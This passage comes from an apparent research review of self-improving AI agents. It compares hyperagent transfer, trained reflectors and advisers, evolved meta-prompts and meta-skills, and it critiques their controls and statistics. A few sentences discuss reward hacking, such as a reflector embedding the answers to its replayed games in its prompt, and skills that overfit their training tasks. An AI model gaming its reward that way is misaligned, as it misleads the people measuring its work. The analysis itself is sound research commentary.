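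With around 100 papers, a difference of two percentage points between versions 55 and 64 could easily be chance, so it was premature to call either one the best. The collapse of version 66 is better evidence because its acceptance rate changed so much. A separate addition counted how often the agent gave each label to check for this problem. In one case, it helped the improver fix an agent that accepted 99% of papers, and accuracy rose from 49% to 63%.

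Other code instructed the improver to try large changes when many rounds remained and safer ones near the end. Nobody had asked for any of these features. Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer to general capabilities like tracking and memory, but this is their interpretation from reading the code. They didn't remove the features one at a time to see which mattered.

A much simpler change, an evolved prompt that says to study the results and fix weaknesses, might account for most of the difference between the evolved and original improvers. The original improver's prompt didn't tell it to raise the score or read the results, although the program had the location of the result files. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the starting program simple to leave room for the search. A useful control would add one sentence with that instruction to the original improver's prompt and run it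 for the same 50 rounds. The customized Darwin Gödel Machine's score of 0.590 on paper review suggests that such instructions can help a lot.

### How much of the gain was formatting

The original task agent scored 0.0 at grading because its answers were not in the required format. The labels in the full collection are roughly balanced, so a program that gave every solution the same valid label would score about 0.25 on it. If the test tasks are similarly balanced, an agent could gain about 0.25 without judging any mathematics.

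Repairing the format would probably add more than that, because the underlying model, OpenAI's o4-mini, can already do some mathematics. Luong and colleagues wrote a grading prompt called ProofAutoGrader for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhang and colleagues used it as a baseline, probably with o4-mini. It scored 0.670 on their test tasks, higher than any of the ten runs with a transferred improver in the table. So the evolved graders did about as well as one careful prompt from human experts, and possibly slightly worse.

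The score of the original task agent with only its output format repaired is missing. If it were 0.50, the transferred improvers would have added about 0.13 through better grading, and the rest of the 0.63 would come from the format. Some of the work beyond fixing the format was also basic. In a longer run, an early edit that defined the four labels corrected the agent's tendency to solve the problem instead of grading the solution.

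Paper review had the same obstacle, and an early edit in the best reviewer's history added an instruction to answer with exactly "accept" or "reject". The improvers had therefore already been through a search in which invalid answers caused a score of zero before they were applied to grading. Both tasks also require judging a document and choosing from a few labels, so code that detects overused labels is useful in both. A new domain without these similarities would be a harder test of transfer.

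The formatting problem still revealed a real difference between the improvers. The original improver had 50 rounds to repair the output and mostly failed, while the evolved ones succeeded every time. Noticing that every answer is invalid and fixing the cause is an elementary but real part of improving an agent. The experiment gives much weaker evidence that the evolved improvers were better at making a working grader more accurate.

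In a further run, Zhang and colleagues combined a transferred improver with ProofAutoGrader, which already produced valid answers, and let the system evolve for 200 rounds. The score on the 100 test tasks rose from 0.670 to 0.700. On all 1,000 tasks, including those used for practice and validation, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601.

The new grader recognized 43 solutions as "almost" correct, up from 13 with the original, but the share of fully correct solutions that it labelled correctly fell by six percentage points. Its prompt listed common mistakes with counts from earlier evaluations, such as 11 cases of missed partial credit, so the improver was evidently using the record of those evaluations. The gain is evidence that the system can improve a working grader, but Zhang and colleagues report no matching run in which the original improver started from ProofAutoGrader, so it is unclear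 how much the transfer helped.

### Choosing which hyperagents to move

The five transferred hyperagents were not typical members of their archives. Zhang and colleagues chose the agent in each run whose descendants had improved on it most, using a growth score:

$$G(i)=\frac{1}{|D(i)|}\sum_{j\in D(i)}(\alpha_j-\alpha_i)\,0.6^{d(i,j)}$$

Here $D(i)$ is the set of descendants of agent $i$, $\alpha$ is an agent's score on the original tasks, and $d(i,j)$ is the number of generations between $i$ and $j$. Each extra generation reduces the weight of a gain by 40%, because agent $i$ contributes less to later gains. Only agents with at least three descendants were eligible.

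The rule can reward an agent for being easy to repair. An agent that scores 0.50 and has three children that each score 0.60 gets a growth score of 0.06. An agent that scores 0.0 because of a small bug and has three children that each score 0.50 gets 0.30, even if any competent improver could have fixed the bug.

The transfer result isn't circular, because the growth score used to choose the agents was based only on the original tasks. But the experiment shows only that each search produced at least one improver that worked in a new domain, and that researchers could find it. An improver picked at random from the archive might do worse. Also transferring the agent with the highest task score from each archive would have tested the alignment assumption directly, by comparing a good task-solver's improver with one chosen for its descendants.

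### The lead after 200 rounds

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the earlier learning would still help when improvers could continue to change. They ran complete hyperagents on grading for 200 rounds, this time with no part of the program frozen. The transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640 (0.550 to 0.720), while those that began from the original program reached 0.610 (0.510 to 0.680). The difference is three tasks in 100 and isn't significant.

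Systems that started from scratch had therefore nearly caught up. They seem to have learned most of what they needed while working on grading itself. Zhang and colleagues report faster progress with transfer, so the main benefit may have been a head start. But each transferred hyperagent came from an earlier run of 100 rounds, which would be more worthwhile for someone who reused the same improver in many domains.

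We also can't measure the head start from the imp@50 results alone. The original hyperagent's 0.0 after 50 rounds was measured with its improver frozen. In ordinary use, the program could have rewritten its improver during those rounds and might have done much better.

There is little sign of compounding, in which each improvement to the improver makes the next one easier. Frozen transferred improvers reached 0.630 in 50 rounds, and transferred hyperagents that could keep rewriting themselves reached 0.640 in 200. Zhang and colleagues point out that gains are harder at higher scores, which could hide some compounding. They also report that progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds and don't claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

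### The sense of separability that survives

Researchers replaced the improver's code and left the original task agent unchanged. The agent's starting score stayed at zero, but the median gain after 50 rounds rose from 0.0 to 0.620. The transplant supports the componential claim that, within these programs, the part that improves the procedure can be separated from the part that performs the task, though some doubt remains about shared tools.

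The separation is between pieces of text and code. Every model's weights stayed frozen, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the edits for both the original improver and the evolved ones. Claude could already read results, diagnose faults and write the necessary code, but the original program rarely got it to do so. The experiment therefore can't show whether Claude's weights contain a separate ability to improve agents.

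It also provides little evidence about whether task scores predict improving scores across different models. The researchers can construct two programs with the same task agent and very different improvers, so task scores don't determine improving scores when such hybrids are included. But they made those hybrids by removing code, and task scores may still predict improving scores among developers' ordinary models.

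The evidence only partly supports the acquisitional claim. During the original runs, the hyperagents became better at both the tasks and improving, so the learning didn't raise one ability alone. Zhang and colleagues later removed the task-specific gains and found that the improver still worked. They could do this because the two sets of changes are in files that a person can edit separately, unlike changes to a model's weights.

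## Training a model to improve other agents

The hyperagents learned only by changing code and notes. Other researchers have trained a model's weights to make it better at improving other agents. This kind of training could test the acquisitional claim more directly, but the test also requires the model's own task scores. The researchers measured the improvement but mostly left out those scores.

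### A reflector that writes for an actor

In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model (the reflector) to write instructions for another (the actor). The actor plays text-based games, and its weights stay fixed. The reflector reads a record of the actor's last three or five games, analyses what went wrong and writes a new system prompt. The actor then plays a fresh batch of games with that prompt, attempting each game once.

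The training used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's outputs more likely the more reward they earn. If the reflector has read about games $x_1,\dots,x_k$ and written the prompt $p'$, its reward is

$$R(p')=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r(M,p',x_j)$$

where $r$ is the score of the actor $M$. The games in this formula are the ones the reflector has just read about, which the actor replays with the new prompt. New games come in only when the researchers test the trained reflector. A reflector could therefore earn reward by writing the solutions of those few games into the prompt, so its instructions tell it to write for future tasks.

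The training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The reflector writes eight prompts from the same record, the actor tries each one, and every prompt gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes prompts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all eight prompts score zero, the reflector learns nothing from that record. This happens more often when the games are hard and there are only three of them.

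A reflector could also memorize one good prompt for each type of task. To keep this from helping, Shalev and colleagues tested on types of task not used in training. In ALFWorld, the household benchmark, the reflector trained on tasks such as cleaning or heating an object and was tested on cooling an object and placing two objects. In MiniHack, a set of small dungeon grids, the reflector for that benchmark trained on tasks such as eating and wielding and was tested on tasks including reading a scroll and zapping a wand. They trained a separate reflector for each benchmark and batch size.

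The table gives success rates in per cent. For each reflector, the researchers ran ten sessions of ten prompts and averaged the success rates of the best prompt from each session.

| Held-out task type | Initial prompt | Untrained, 3 games | Trained, 3 games | Untrained, 5 games | Trained, 5 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: cool an object | 13.3 | 42.4 | 49.2 | 38.8 | 48.0 |
| ALFWorld: place two objects | 27.7 | 34.6 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 41.2 |
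| MiniHack: dark room | 35.0 | 48.4 | 51.9 | 42.8 | 48.1 |
| MiniHack: read | 29.1 | 34.7 | 38.4 | 32.2 | 40.0 |
| MiniHack: put on | 24.8 | 26.6 | 30.0 | 22.8 | 34.1 |
| MiniHack: zap | 10.4 | 18.8 | 14.1 | 23.1 | 27.8 |

The trained reflector did better than the untrained one in every comparison except zapping with three games. Its advantage over all 12 comparisons averaged 6 points. The average was 3.4 points with three games and 8.5 with five, partly because the untrained reflector usually did worse when it had to read more.

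The lessons are fairly simple. On the cooling tasks, the reflector identified that the actor lacked a method for cooling objects and suggested trying places like the fridge. No training task had involved cooling, so this lesson must have come from the record or from general knowledge.

The gains over the initial prompt are much less certain than the gains over the untrained reflector. Shalev and colleagues picked the best of ten prompts using the same games they used for the reported score, and they did not give the initial prompt ten tries. When they reran the initial prompt on the MiniHack tasks, its score had a standard deviation of 5 to 7 points. By the earlier calculation for worthless variants, the best of ten such runs would look 8 to 11 points better than the average run. Luck could therefore account for most of the trained reflectors' average gain over the initial prompt on MiniHack,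 which was about 11 points, but not for the 35-point gain on the cooling tasks. The comparison with the untrained reflector is fairer because the trained and untrained reflectors both had ten tries.

### From dungeons to households

Shalev and colleagues also tested the reflectors trained only on MiniHack on all six types of ALFWorld task. The reflector trained with five games did better than the untrained one on four types and worse on the other two, by 4 to 5 points. Its gains included a rise from 21.9% to 40.6% on heating an object. The reflector trained with three games did worse than the untrained one on all six types, by 8.5 points on average. On cleaning an object, it scored 39.6%, compared with 56.7% without training.

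Even in the successful case, the size of the gain depends on the baseline. The untrained reflector works better in ALFWorld when it reads three games instead of five. Against that version, the trained five-game reflector's average advantage falls from 5.8 points to less than 2. Training on one benchmark can help on a very different one, but it can also do harm, and with only one trained reflector for each setting, we can't tell how often to expect either. Shalev and colleagues think the trained three-game reflector had too little reward to learn from, which is plausible given how GRPO works. But the same reflector improved on most of the held-out MiniHack tasks, so it evidently learned something that didn't suit ALFWorld.

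### A small model that designs workflows

The earlier *Weak-for-Strong* (Nie, Feng and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model to write workflows for larger models and revise them over several turns. A workflow is a Python function that can call the larger model any number of times, run code and combine the answers. The larger models were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, which are now several generations old, so the scores are useful only for comparing improvers.

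The researchers treat the design of a workflow as a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which the current state contains everything that the next choice depends on. The state $s_i$ holds the task description, earlier workflows and their results. The action $a_i$ is an analysis followed by a new workflow. The system runs the workflow on validation questions and returns feedback $f_i$, which consists of its accuracy and some examples of wrong answers. The next state is $s_{i+1}=[s_i;a_i;f_i]$. With $v_i$ for the accuracy, the reward is

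$$r_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v_i \text{ beats every earlier workflow}\\ 0.5 & \text{if } v_i \text{ beats only the previous one}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

To collect training data, the untrained model wrote five candidates at each turn, and the best one became part of the next state. The researchers kept the others as examples too. They then trained the model by reward-weighted regression, which imitates all the recorded actions but gives the better ones more weight:

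$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t e^{r_t/\tau}\,\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a_t$. (The published formula has a plus sign between the two factors, which must be a misprint, because the reward would then have no effect on the training.) With $\tau=0.4$, a workflow that beat all earlier ones counts about twelve times as much as one that improved nothing. Training used only 212 sequences of one or two turns and took one GPU-hour.

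The improver trained on five benchmarks and then produced workflows for two new ones. On GPQA, a set of science questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 45.9% with these workflows and 39.8% with workflows from the same system without the training. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it scored 95.4% and 92.7%, respectively. The differences are about eight of 138 questions and three or four of 131 problems, averaged over three tests. Training the improver to imitate the same data without the reward weights gave 39.6% on GPQA and 94.3% on HumanEval, so the weights seem to have mattered more on GPQA.

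The largest gain was on one of the training benchmarks, a set of arithmetic word problems with large numbers, where the score rose from 60.6% to 76.6%. The improver's workflow has GPT-4o-mini write five programs that solve the problem, runs them and takes the most common answer. All five workflows that Nie and colleagues print for the training benchmarks generate several answers and choose among them. The improver may mainly have learned that this method works, which would help on many question-answering benchmarks even if the improver were no better at diagnosing failures. One could test this by adding the method to the untrained model's instructions.

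Nie and colleagues also used GPT-4o as the improver in the same system. On two sets of mathematics problems, one of them new, GPT-4o was a worse improver than the trained 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o is very probably better at mathematics than the small model, and if so, this is the crossover that a double dissociation requires. But they don't report the small model's own scores on these problems.

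### Small advisers and frontier models

The same crossover appears with current models. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) used GRPO to train a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model as an adviser to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The adviser reads ten questions with gpt-oss-20b's answers and a mark for each, then writes one prompt to use for all questions. As in the reflector study, its reward is gpt-oss-20b's accuracy when it answers the same ten questions again with this prompt. Each training run used 12,800 prompts.

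The table shows gpt-oss-20b's percentage accuracy on new questions with each adviser's prompts. The researchers trained a separate adviser for each benchmark.

| Adviser | Enigmata (puzzles) | BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning) | PlanBench (stacking blocks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 9B model | 51.6 | 27.5 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8 | 23.0 | 43.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4 | 22.2 | 58.1 |

On all three benchmarks, the trained adviser's gains over the baseline prompt were more than twice those of the same model without training. It also learned to revise prompts, although it had only practised writing them from scratch. When every adviser revised the same ten puzzle prompts, the trained one raised the score by 9.6 points, Sol by 2.8 and Opus by 2.0.

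Sol and Opus would surely solve more of these puzzles than a 9-billion-parameter model. The result is therefore good evidence that a model's task scores don't determine how well it writes prompts for another model, at least when one of the models being compared has been trained to write such prompts. It is weaker evidence about models released without that training.

During training, the adviser also saw how gpt-oss-20b responded to thousands of prompts, which Sol and Opus had not seen. Singhal and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at its lowest reasoning effort and chose benchmarks on which more effort raises its score a lot. An adviser could therefore do well just by learning to write prompts that make gpt-oss-20b reason for longer. The best evidence against this explanation comes from a fourth benchmark, made up of logic problems that none of the advisers had trained on, where all three trained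 advisers beat the untrained model and roughly matched Opus. But longer reasoning could also help on logic problems, so it would be useful to compare the prompts at equal numbers of tokens.

Training can also teach a model to improve other models' weights. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to the recipes for training small language models. Running every proposal would have cost over $16 million by their estimate, so a second model predicted most of the results, and the researchers ran some of the highest-rated proposals to correct its predictions. On held-out recipes for ordinary text-predicting models, the untrained model's proposals worsened results by an average of 7.9 thousandths of a bit per byte of text. The trained model's proposals improved results by an average of 17.1 thousandths, and GPT-6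 Sol's by 6.5. About 39% of the trained model's proposals still made results worse.

### An evolved instruction instead of new weights

In *META-TTL*, Lou, Chen and colleagues (2026) train an improver model by optimizing its meta-prompt, the text that tells it how to rewrite an actor's system prompt. The actor attempts one task several times in a row, with the environment reset each time. After each attempt, the improver reads the record and rewrites the actor's system prompt. In the main experiments, the actor is Gemini-3-Flash and the improver is GPT-5.

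A session of $K$ attempts has the score

$$\text{W-AUC}=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} k\,J_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} k\,J_{\max}}$$

where $J_k$ is the reward in attempt $k$ and $J_{\max}$ the highest possible reward. Later attempts count for more. With six attempts, the last one makes up 6/21 of the score and the first 1/21.

In each round of the search, a language model studies one full session, separates the facts about that task from the faults in how GPT-5 gave advice, and proposes a new meta-prompt. The new version replaces the old one only if it does better on validation tasks. After 12 to 15 rounds, the researchers freeze the meta-prompt and use it on new tasks.

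Jericho is a collection of text adventures. On three of its games that were not used in the search, the average score was 0.414 with the evolved meta-prompt, 0.286 with the original meta-prompt and 0.228 with no rewriting. On a web-navigation benchmark, the score on two new websites rose from 0.722 to 0.766, and on customer-service tasks in a new domain it rose from 0.433 to 0.583. Only the meta-prompt has to work on new games, websites and domains. The actor attempts the same task repeatedly, so its rewritten system prompt can include the solution to a puzzle in the game it is playing.

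The evolved meta-prompts give GPT-5 general advice about improving. According to one passage, if the actor keeps doing something it was told not to do, the problem is that it isn't following the guidance, so repeating the guidance won't help. Another passage says to protect the best known behaviour and try uncertain moves where failure would do little harm.

Lou and colleagues also trained an improver's weights, with much less success. They trained Qwen3-4B as the improver using GRPO, while Gemini-3-Flash still played the Jericho games.

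| Improver | Games used in training | New games |
|---|---|---|
| No improver | 0.195 | 0.228 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0.146 | 0.168 |
| Qwen3-4B, weights trained by GRPO | 0.150 | 0.174 |
| Qwen3-4B with an evolved meta-prompt | 0.164 | 0.232 |

The first row comes from the main experiment, which used the same actor and games. If the figures are comparable, the untrained Qwen3-4B made the actor worse, GRPO hardly changed this, and the evolved meta-prompt only brought the actor back to about where it had started on new games. So good advice about how to improve an agent didn't make up for a weak improver. The result doesn't show that training weights is generally worse than evolving a meta-prompt. GRPO had 1,920 rollouts, far fewer than the 12,800 prompts in the study by Singhal and colleagues, and a long adventure game gives a less direct signal than ten puzzles with right and wrong answers.

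LaMer, another system from 2026, also trains a language model with reinforcement learning to do better over repeated attempts at a task. But as Shalev and colleagues describe it, a single model is both actor and reflector, and training changes the weights used for both roles. The model learns to explore, reflect and adapt its own behaviour. A higher score on the last attempt could come from better reflection, better use of the reflection or better play, so we can't tell from LaMer's results whether the model has become better at improving other agents.

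### One attempt at each task

Giving an improver a memory doesn't necessarily make it better. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (Hu, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, studies agents that see each task only once and have to carry what they learn to the next. It builds on *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), or ACE, which adapts an agent by changing its context but not its weights. In ACE, an optimizer adds lessons to a "playbook" that the agent reads.

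Hu gave the optimizer a persistent state so that it could also learn across tasks how to write better lessons. One of two versions started with a state built by retrying tasks offline. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, neither version reliably beat the corresponding version of ACE without the state. With a smaller model, the optimizer with a state wrote a much longer playbook, and the agent did worse.

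A second experiment tested whether ACE still helped on Toolathlon, a harder and more varied benchmark of tool use. ACE gave no consistent improvement over agents that didn't adapt. This is evidence about whether agents can adapt from their experience on such tasks, but the experiment didn't test whether an optimizer can learn to improve those agents.

Hu proposes three possible bottlenecks. The first is whether experience recurs. AppWorld's tasks are related and use the same apps, so a lesson from one task often helps with the next, but an agent on Toolathlon may seldom meet the same situation twice. The second is whether the stored state is usable, since a playbook that grows without pruning can make good advice hard to find. The third is failure attribution, which means working out whether a failure was the agent's fault and what it should have done.

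To study failure attribution, Hu built an automated procedure that compared the agent's actions with the benchmark's internal files, and applied it to 74 Toolathlon tasks that agents often failed. The procedure reported a problem with the benchmark for all 74 tasks, but a well-supported fault in the agent for only 35. In the other 39 cases, an improver that assumed the agent was at fault could have written a rule to correct a mistake the agent hadn't made. Hu chose the tasks because agents failed them, so the figures don't estimate how much of Toolathlon is faulty. The benchmark problems also may not have caused the failures.

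The successful studies mostly avoided these bottlenecks. Shalev and colleagues gave the reflector several games of the same type and chose the best prompt on a fixed set of games. Lou and colleagues let the actor repeat each task three to six times and tested every new meta-prompt before accepting it. Singhal and colleagues removed training questions that no prompt seemed to affect, which cut some training sets by up to half. A deployed agent often cannot retry a task or filter out tasks that no prompt seems to affect. Hu's negative results are therefore compatible with the positive ones, but they suggest that a trained improver may do worse outside these conditions.

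### The improver's own task score

Shalev and colleagues have half of the measurement that the acquisitional claim needs, which is the reflector's task score before training. The untrained reflector is the same model as the actor, so this is the actor's score with the initial prompt, for example 13.3% on the cooling tasks. The score after training is missing because the trained reflector never played the games. Measuring it would only require loading the trained reflector's weights into the actor and running the initial prompt again. Judging by the times they report for their other tests, forty runs on one task type would probably take less than an hour on their hardware.

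The reflector's own task score may have changed during training. The reflector read many records of games, each marked as a success or failure, and was rewarded for working out what the actor should have done. This may have made it a better player, and its better prompts may partly reflect a better understanding of the games. Training on a single kind of output could also have made it a worse player. If its score fell, we could rule out the explanation that it improved the actor only because it had learned to play.

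Nie and colleagues report no task score for their improver before or after training. Lou and colleagues' comparison of training methods also lacks a task score for Qwen3-4B, although GRPO produced little improvement to explain with that model. Singhal and colleagues measure how well gpt-oss-20b answers with the adviser's prompts, but not how well the adviser would answer the questions itself.

Meta-TTL's main experiment needs no such measurement, because GPT-5's weights don't change. GPT-5's score on a task without the meta-prompt can't have changed, but the prompts it rewrites with the meta-prompt have become more useful to another model. This supports the acquisitional claim for learning stored in text. It would still be worth testing GPT-5 on the games with the meta-prompt in its context, because advice such as protecting the best known behaviour might also help a player.

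When learning is stored in a model's weights, a full test would also need the usual control. For the reflector, that control is a second copy of its base model, given the same amount of training in playing the games.

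## Written improvement methods in new domains and with other models

The evolved instruction that made GPT-5 a better adviser in Meta-TTL is a meta-skill, a learned method for improving agents or creating skills. Four studies from 2026 tested how well meta-skills written as text work on new tasks, in new domains or with other models.

### A meta-skill that rewrites itself

*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) begins with a short guide to improving skills, which a model called the meta agent follows. The meta agent reads the record of a task agent's attempts, writes one or two new versions of that agent's skill, and has them scored. A separate reviewer examines each version without seeing the meta agent's reasoning, and rejects it if, for example, the task agent never loaded it. The meta agent picks a version to continue from and repeats the process.

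To improve the guide itself, the meta agent uses it on a set $D$ of practice problems from several domains. Each problem $q$ provides a starting skill $s_q$ and some tasks to score it on. If the meta agent turns $s_q$ into $s_q^*(m)$ by following meta-skill $m$, and $S_q$ is the average score on those tasks, the meta-skill's score is

$$\text{meta-score}(m)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q\in D}\Big[S_q\big(s_q^*(m)\big)-S_q(s_q)\Big]$$

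Unlike the meta-utility in STOP, this subtracts the starting score. Averaging over domains favours advice that helps in more than one of them.

The meta agent edits the meta-skill by the same procedure, and uses each version it selects to guide the next round. In one round, it found that the original meta-skill accepted ties too easily. On a task about exporting the parts of a 3D scene, the original had allowed two new skills in a row even though the checking program kept reporting the same fault. The meta agent added a rule that a tied version must show progress on the fault it was meant to fix. The meta-score rose from 0.55 to 0.83. In later use, the meta agent selected 54% of tied versions with the refined meta-skill and 83% with the original, so the new text changed its behaviour. No test isolates how much this rule contributed to the scores.

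Tao and colleagues then froze the refined guide and used it to write a separate skill for each of 83 SkillsBench tasks, with GPT-6 Luna in every role.

| Source of the task agent's skill | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No skill | 45.5 |
| SkillEvolver, an earlier method with a fixed meta-skill | 54.5 |
| Original meta-skill | 55.9 |
| People | 56.4 |
| Refined meta-skill | 60.7 |

Comparing the original and refined meta-skills is the relevant test of transfer, because nothing else changed. The refined one scored 4.8 points higher overall. Its pass rate was about 17 points higher on average on the 28 tasks in mathematics, media and software engineering, but about one point lower on the other 55 tasks.

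Chance could account for much of this. If two independently written skills for the same task typically differ by 30 points in pass rate, the standard error of the average difference across the 83 test tasks would be about 3.3 points. At least one practice problem, the 3D scene, also seems to be among the test tasks. A single task can contribute at most 1.2 points, but a score that excluded all the practice problems would be a cleaner measure.

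The method also outperformed human-written skills with GPT-5.6 Luna (66.5% against 61.2%) and in a different harness, OpenCode (56.9% against 53.3%). On three problems about speeding up code for graphics processors, it reached 1.62 times the speed of the reference code, compared with 1.18 times for SkillEvolver. But Tao and colleagues don't report the original meta-skill's results in any of these settings. The original meta-skill did nearly as well as the human-written skills in the main experiment, so it's unclear how much the refinement added here.

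### A rewrite without any data

Earlier tests of improvers often lacked a control for general knowledge. In the hyperagent transplant, for example, a better prompt written without any experience might have produced most of the gain. *FREEEvolve* (Kong, Hui and colleagues, 2026) included such a control.

Their improver is Claude Code with a file of advice called an evolution skill. The researchers start it once, with a goal, an agent to improve, practice tasks and a time limit. It then decides which tasks to run, how often to repeat them and when to stop. The original evolution skill contains only broad advice, such as keeping all the evidence and using the available time.

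A second copy of Claude Code improves this skill over 24 hours. It edits the skill's text, has an improver run a full search with the new version, and judges that version by the agent the search produces. The researchers call this meta-evolution. They then freeze the resulting skill and give it to an improver that has 12 hours and starts again from an unimproved agent.

In the no-data variant, a language model rewrote the original skill without seeing any results. The table shows average percentage scores on held-out tasks. Each meta-evolved skill was tested on the same benchmark it came from.

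| Benchmark | Unimproved agent | Original skill | No-data rewrite | Meta-evolved skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-bench (bank customer service) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 37.9 | 47.1 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (grid puzzles) | 55.4 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 59.8 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (grid games) | 61.0 | 61.7 | 64.5 | 70.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 80.9 | 81.4 | 78.7 | 83.1 |

The original skill was so sparse that any competent editor could have added useful advice, such as repeating a close comparison before trusting it. Comparing the no-data rewrite with the meta-evolved skill therefore tests whether the system learned anything more from its 24 hours of experiments. On average, the rewrite gained 1.3 points over the original and the meta-evolved skill gained 6.9, so general knowledge about running experiments seems to explain about a fifth of the gain.

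The rest could come from learning or from selection, because the outer improver could try several versions and keep the best. A stricter control would be to write several versions without data and choose among them in the same way. Each figure also comes from a single search, although Kong and colleagues tested each finished agent three times. With only 29 held-out tasks on τ³-bench and eight games on ARC-AGI-3, differences of a few points mean little.

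### Moving evolution skills between benchmarks

The next table shows the results when an improver applied an evolution skill from one benchmark to another. Each figure is the change in percentage points from the original skill, and an asterisk marks a benchmark used to develop the evolution skill.

| Skill learned on | τ³-bench | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-bench | +13.8* | +7.8 | +9.3 | −4.9 |
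| ARC-AGI-2 | +11.5 | +3.3* | +0.8 | −7.1 |
| τ³-bench and Terminal-Bench | +12.7* | +1.5 | +5.2 | +1.1* |

The skills from a single benchmark helped in four of the six moves and raised scores by an average of 2.9 points across all six. They beat the no-data rewrite in only three. The largest gains came in moves between bank customer service and grid puzzles, so these skills must contain something more general than facts about banking or puzzles.

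Both lowered the Terminal-Bench mean. Kong and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench's hardware and the way its tasks run are too different. Its tasks use a lot of processor time, so running many at once can slow them all down, and a habit that helps on the other benchmarks could hurt here. This explanation is plausible but untested. The agent also started at 81%, which left little room to improve, and the scores after the move varied by 5 to 7 points between runs.

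The skill learned on τ³-bench and Terminal-Bench together improved every reported metric, and Kong and colleagues conclude that more varied practice can produce a more robust improver. The table supports this only weakly, because the practice included Terminal-Bench. On the two benchmarks that were new to both skills, the joint skill produced smaller gains than the skill learned on τ³-bench alone. A better test would be to learn the skill on several other benchmarks and then evaluate it on Terminal-Bench.

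These moves changed the model only slightly. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 or 5, depending on the benchmark, and the improver normally used the same model as the agent. In a separate test on τ³-bench, the improver was the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent's score rose from 35.0% to 52.2% on the practice tasks but ended at 32.2% on the held-out ones, slightly below where it began. Haiku had to write the evolution skill as well as follow it, so we can't tell which part failed. Giving Haiku the skill that Opus 4.8 wrote would help us find out.

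### A fresh skill for each task

Skills often fail when a fix for one task becomes a rule for all tasks. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports 21 cases in which existing methods produced skills that raised scores on the training tasks. Only five kept the whole gain on held-out tasks, and three kept none. In one run, an edit replaced "create summary files when required" with an instruction to always create one. The training score rose by 5 points, but the test score fell by 5.

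The paper's own method, Generalizable Skill Optimization, keeps a meta-skill, which is a six-part guide to reading a task, choosing tools, writing a procedure, checking the result, finding a fault and repairing it. For each new task, the model reads this guide and the task's files, writes a skill, uses it and throws it away, so file names and column headings can't leak into the next task.

When a task fails, the model traces the fault to one part of the guide and rewrites only that part. Let $R$ be the number of validation tasks that the edit fixes and $B$ the number that it breaks. The edit stays only if

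$$R-2B>0$$

An edit passes if it fixes three tasks and breaks one, but not if it fixes four and breaks two. The rule is stricter about edits that break tasks than about edits that pass by chance. If an edit changes the result of only one task, and is equally likely to fix or break it, it passes half the time.

All the methods used the same Qwen model. These are the held-out scores in per cent:

| Benchmark | Test tasks | No skill | Best existing method | Fresh skill per task |
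|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 40 | 27.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| Clinical data analysis in R | 17 | 58.8 | 64.7 | 76.5 |
| Biological data analysis in R | 23 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 60.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 40 | 17.5 | 25.0 | 47.5 |
| HealthBench (clinicians' questions) | 40 | 23.9 | 32.4 | 36.7 |
| Scientific visualization | 20 | 58.3 | 61.4 | 70.0 |

The method led on all six benchmarks, which is unlikely to be luck, though some individual results look noisy. On scientific visualization, it scored lower than the agent with no skill on both the training and validation tasks, but 11.7 points higher on the test.

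It is much less clear that the method learned anything. People wrote the starting guide, and Piao and colleagues don't report how well it works before any edits. Unlike the other methods, theirs also makes an extra model call for each task, checks its output and may retry once. A careful human-written guide and a second attempt could explain most of the gains. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that the result supports the approach as a whole but doesn't identify which part matters.

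The test also did not measure transfer between domains. All six benchmarks used the same starting guide, but edits to one guide were never carried over to another. The two benchmarks in R shared one edited guide, and the other four each had their own. The held-out tasks did involve new software repositories on SWE-bench and new medical specialties on HealthBench, so the shift was larger than in a random split of similar tasks.

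### Changing the model, the task or both

Lin, Yang and Qin (2026), in *Skill-MAS*, combined the two kinds of change. Their meta agent designs a team of agents to answer each question, following a written meta-skill on how to divide the work, define each agent's role and combine the results. To refine the meta-skill, the system tries five teams on each practice question, compares the better and worse attempts, and rewrites the text. It repeats this for up to ten rounds and keeps the version with the best practice score. This meta-skill is a method for building procedures, whereas an evolution skill is a method for searching over them.

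The researchers refined meta-skills with GPT-5.4-Nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on two benchmarks. BrowseComp-Plus consists of research questions with several clues, and VitaBench simulates jobs such as ordering food and booking travel. They then used each meta-skill in all four combinations of model and benchmark. The table shows the gain over the initial meta-skill in percentage points.

| Tested on | Same model and task | Other model | Other task | Both changed |
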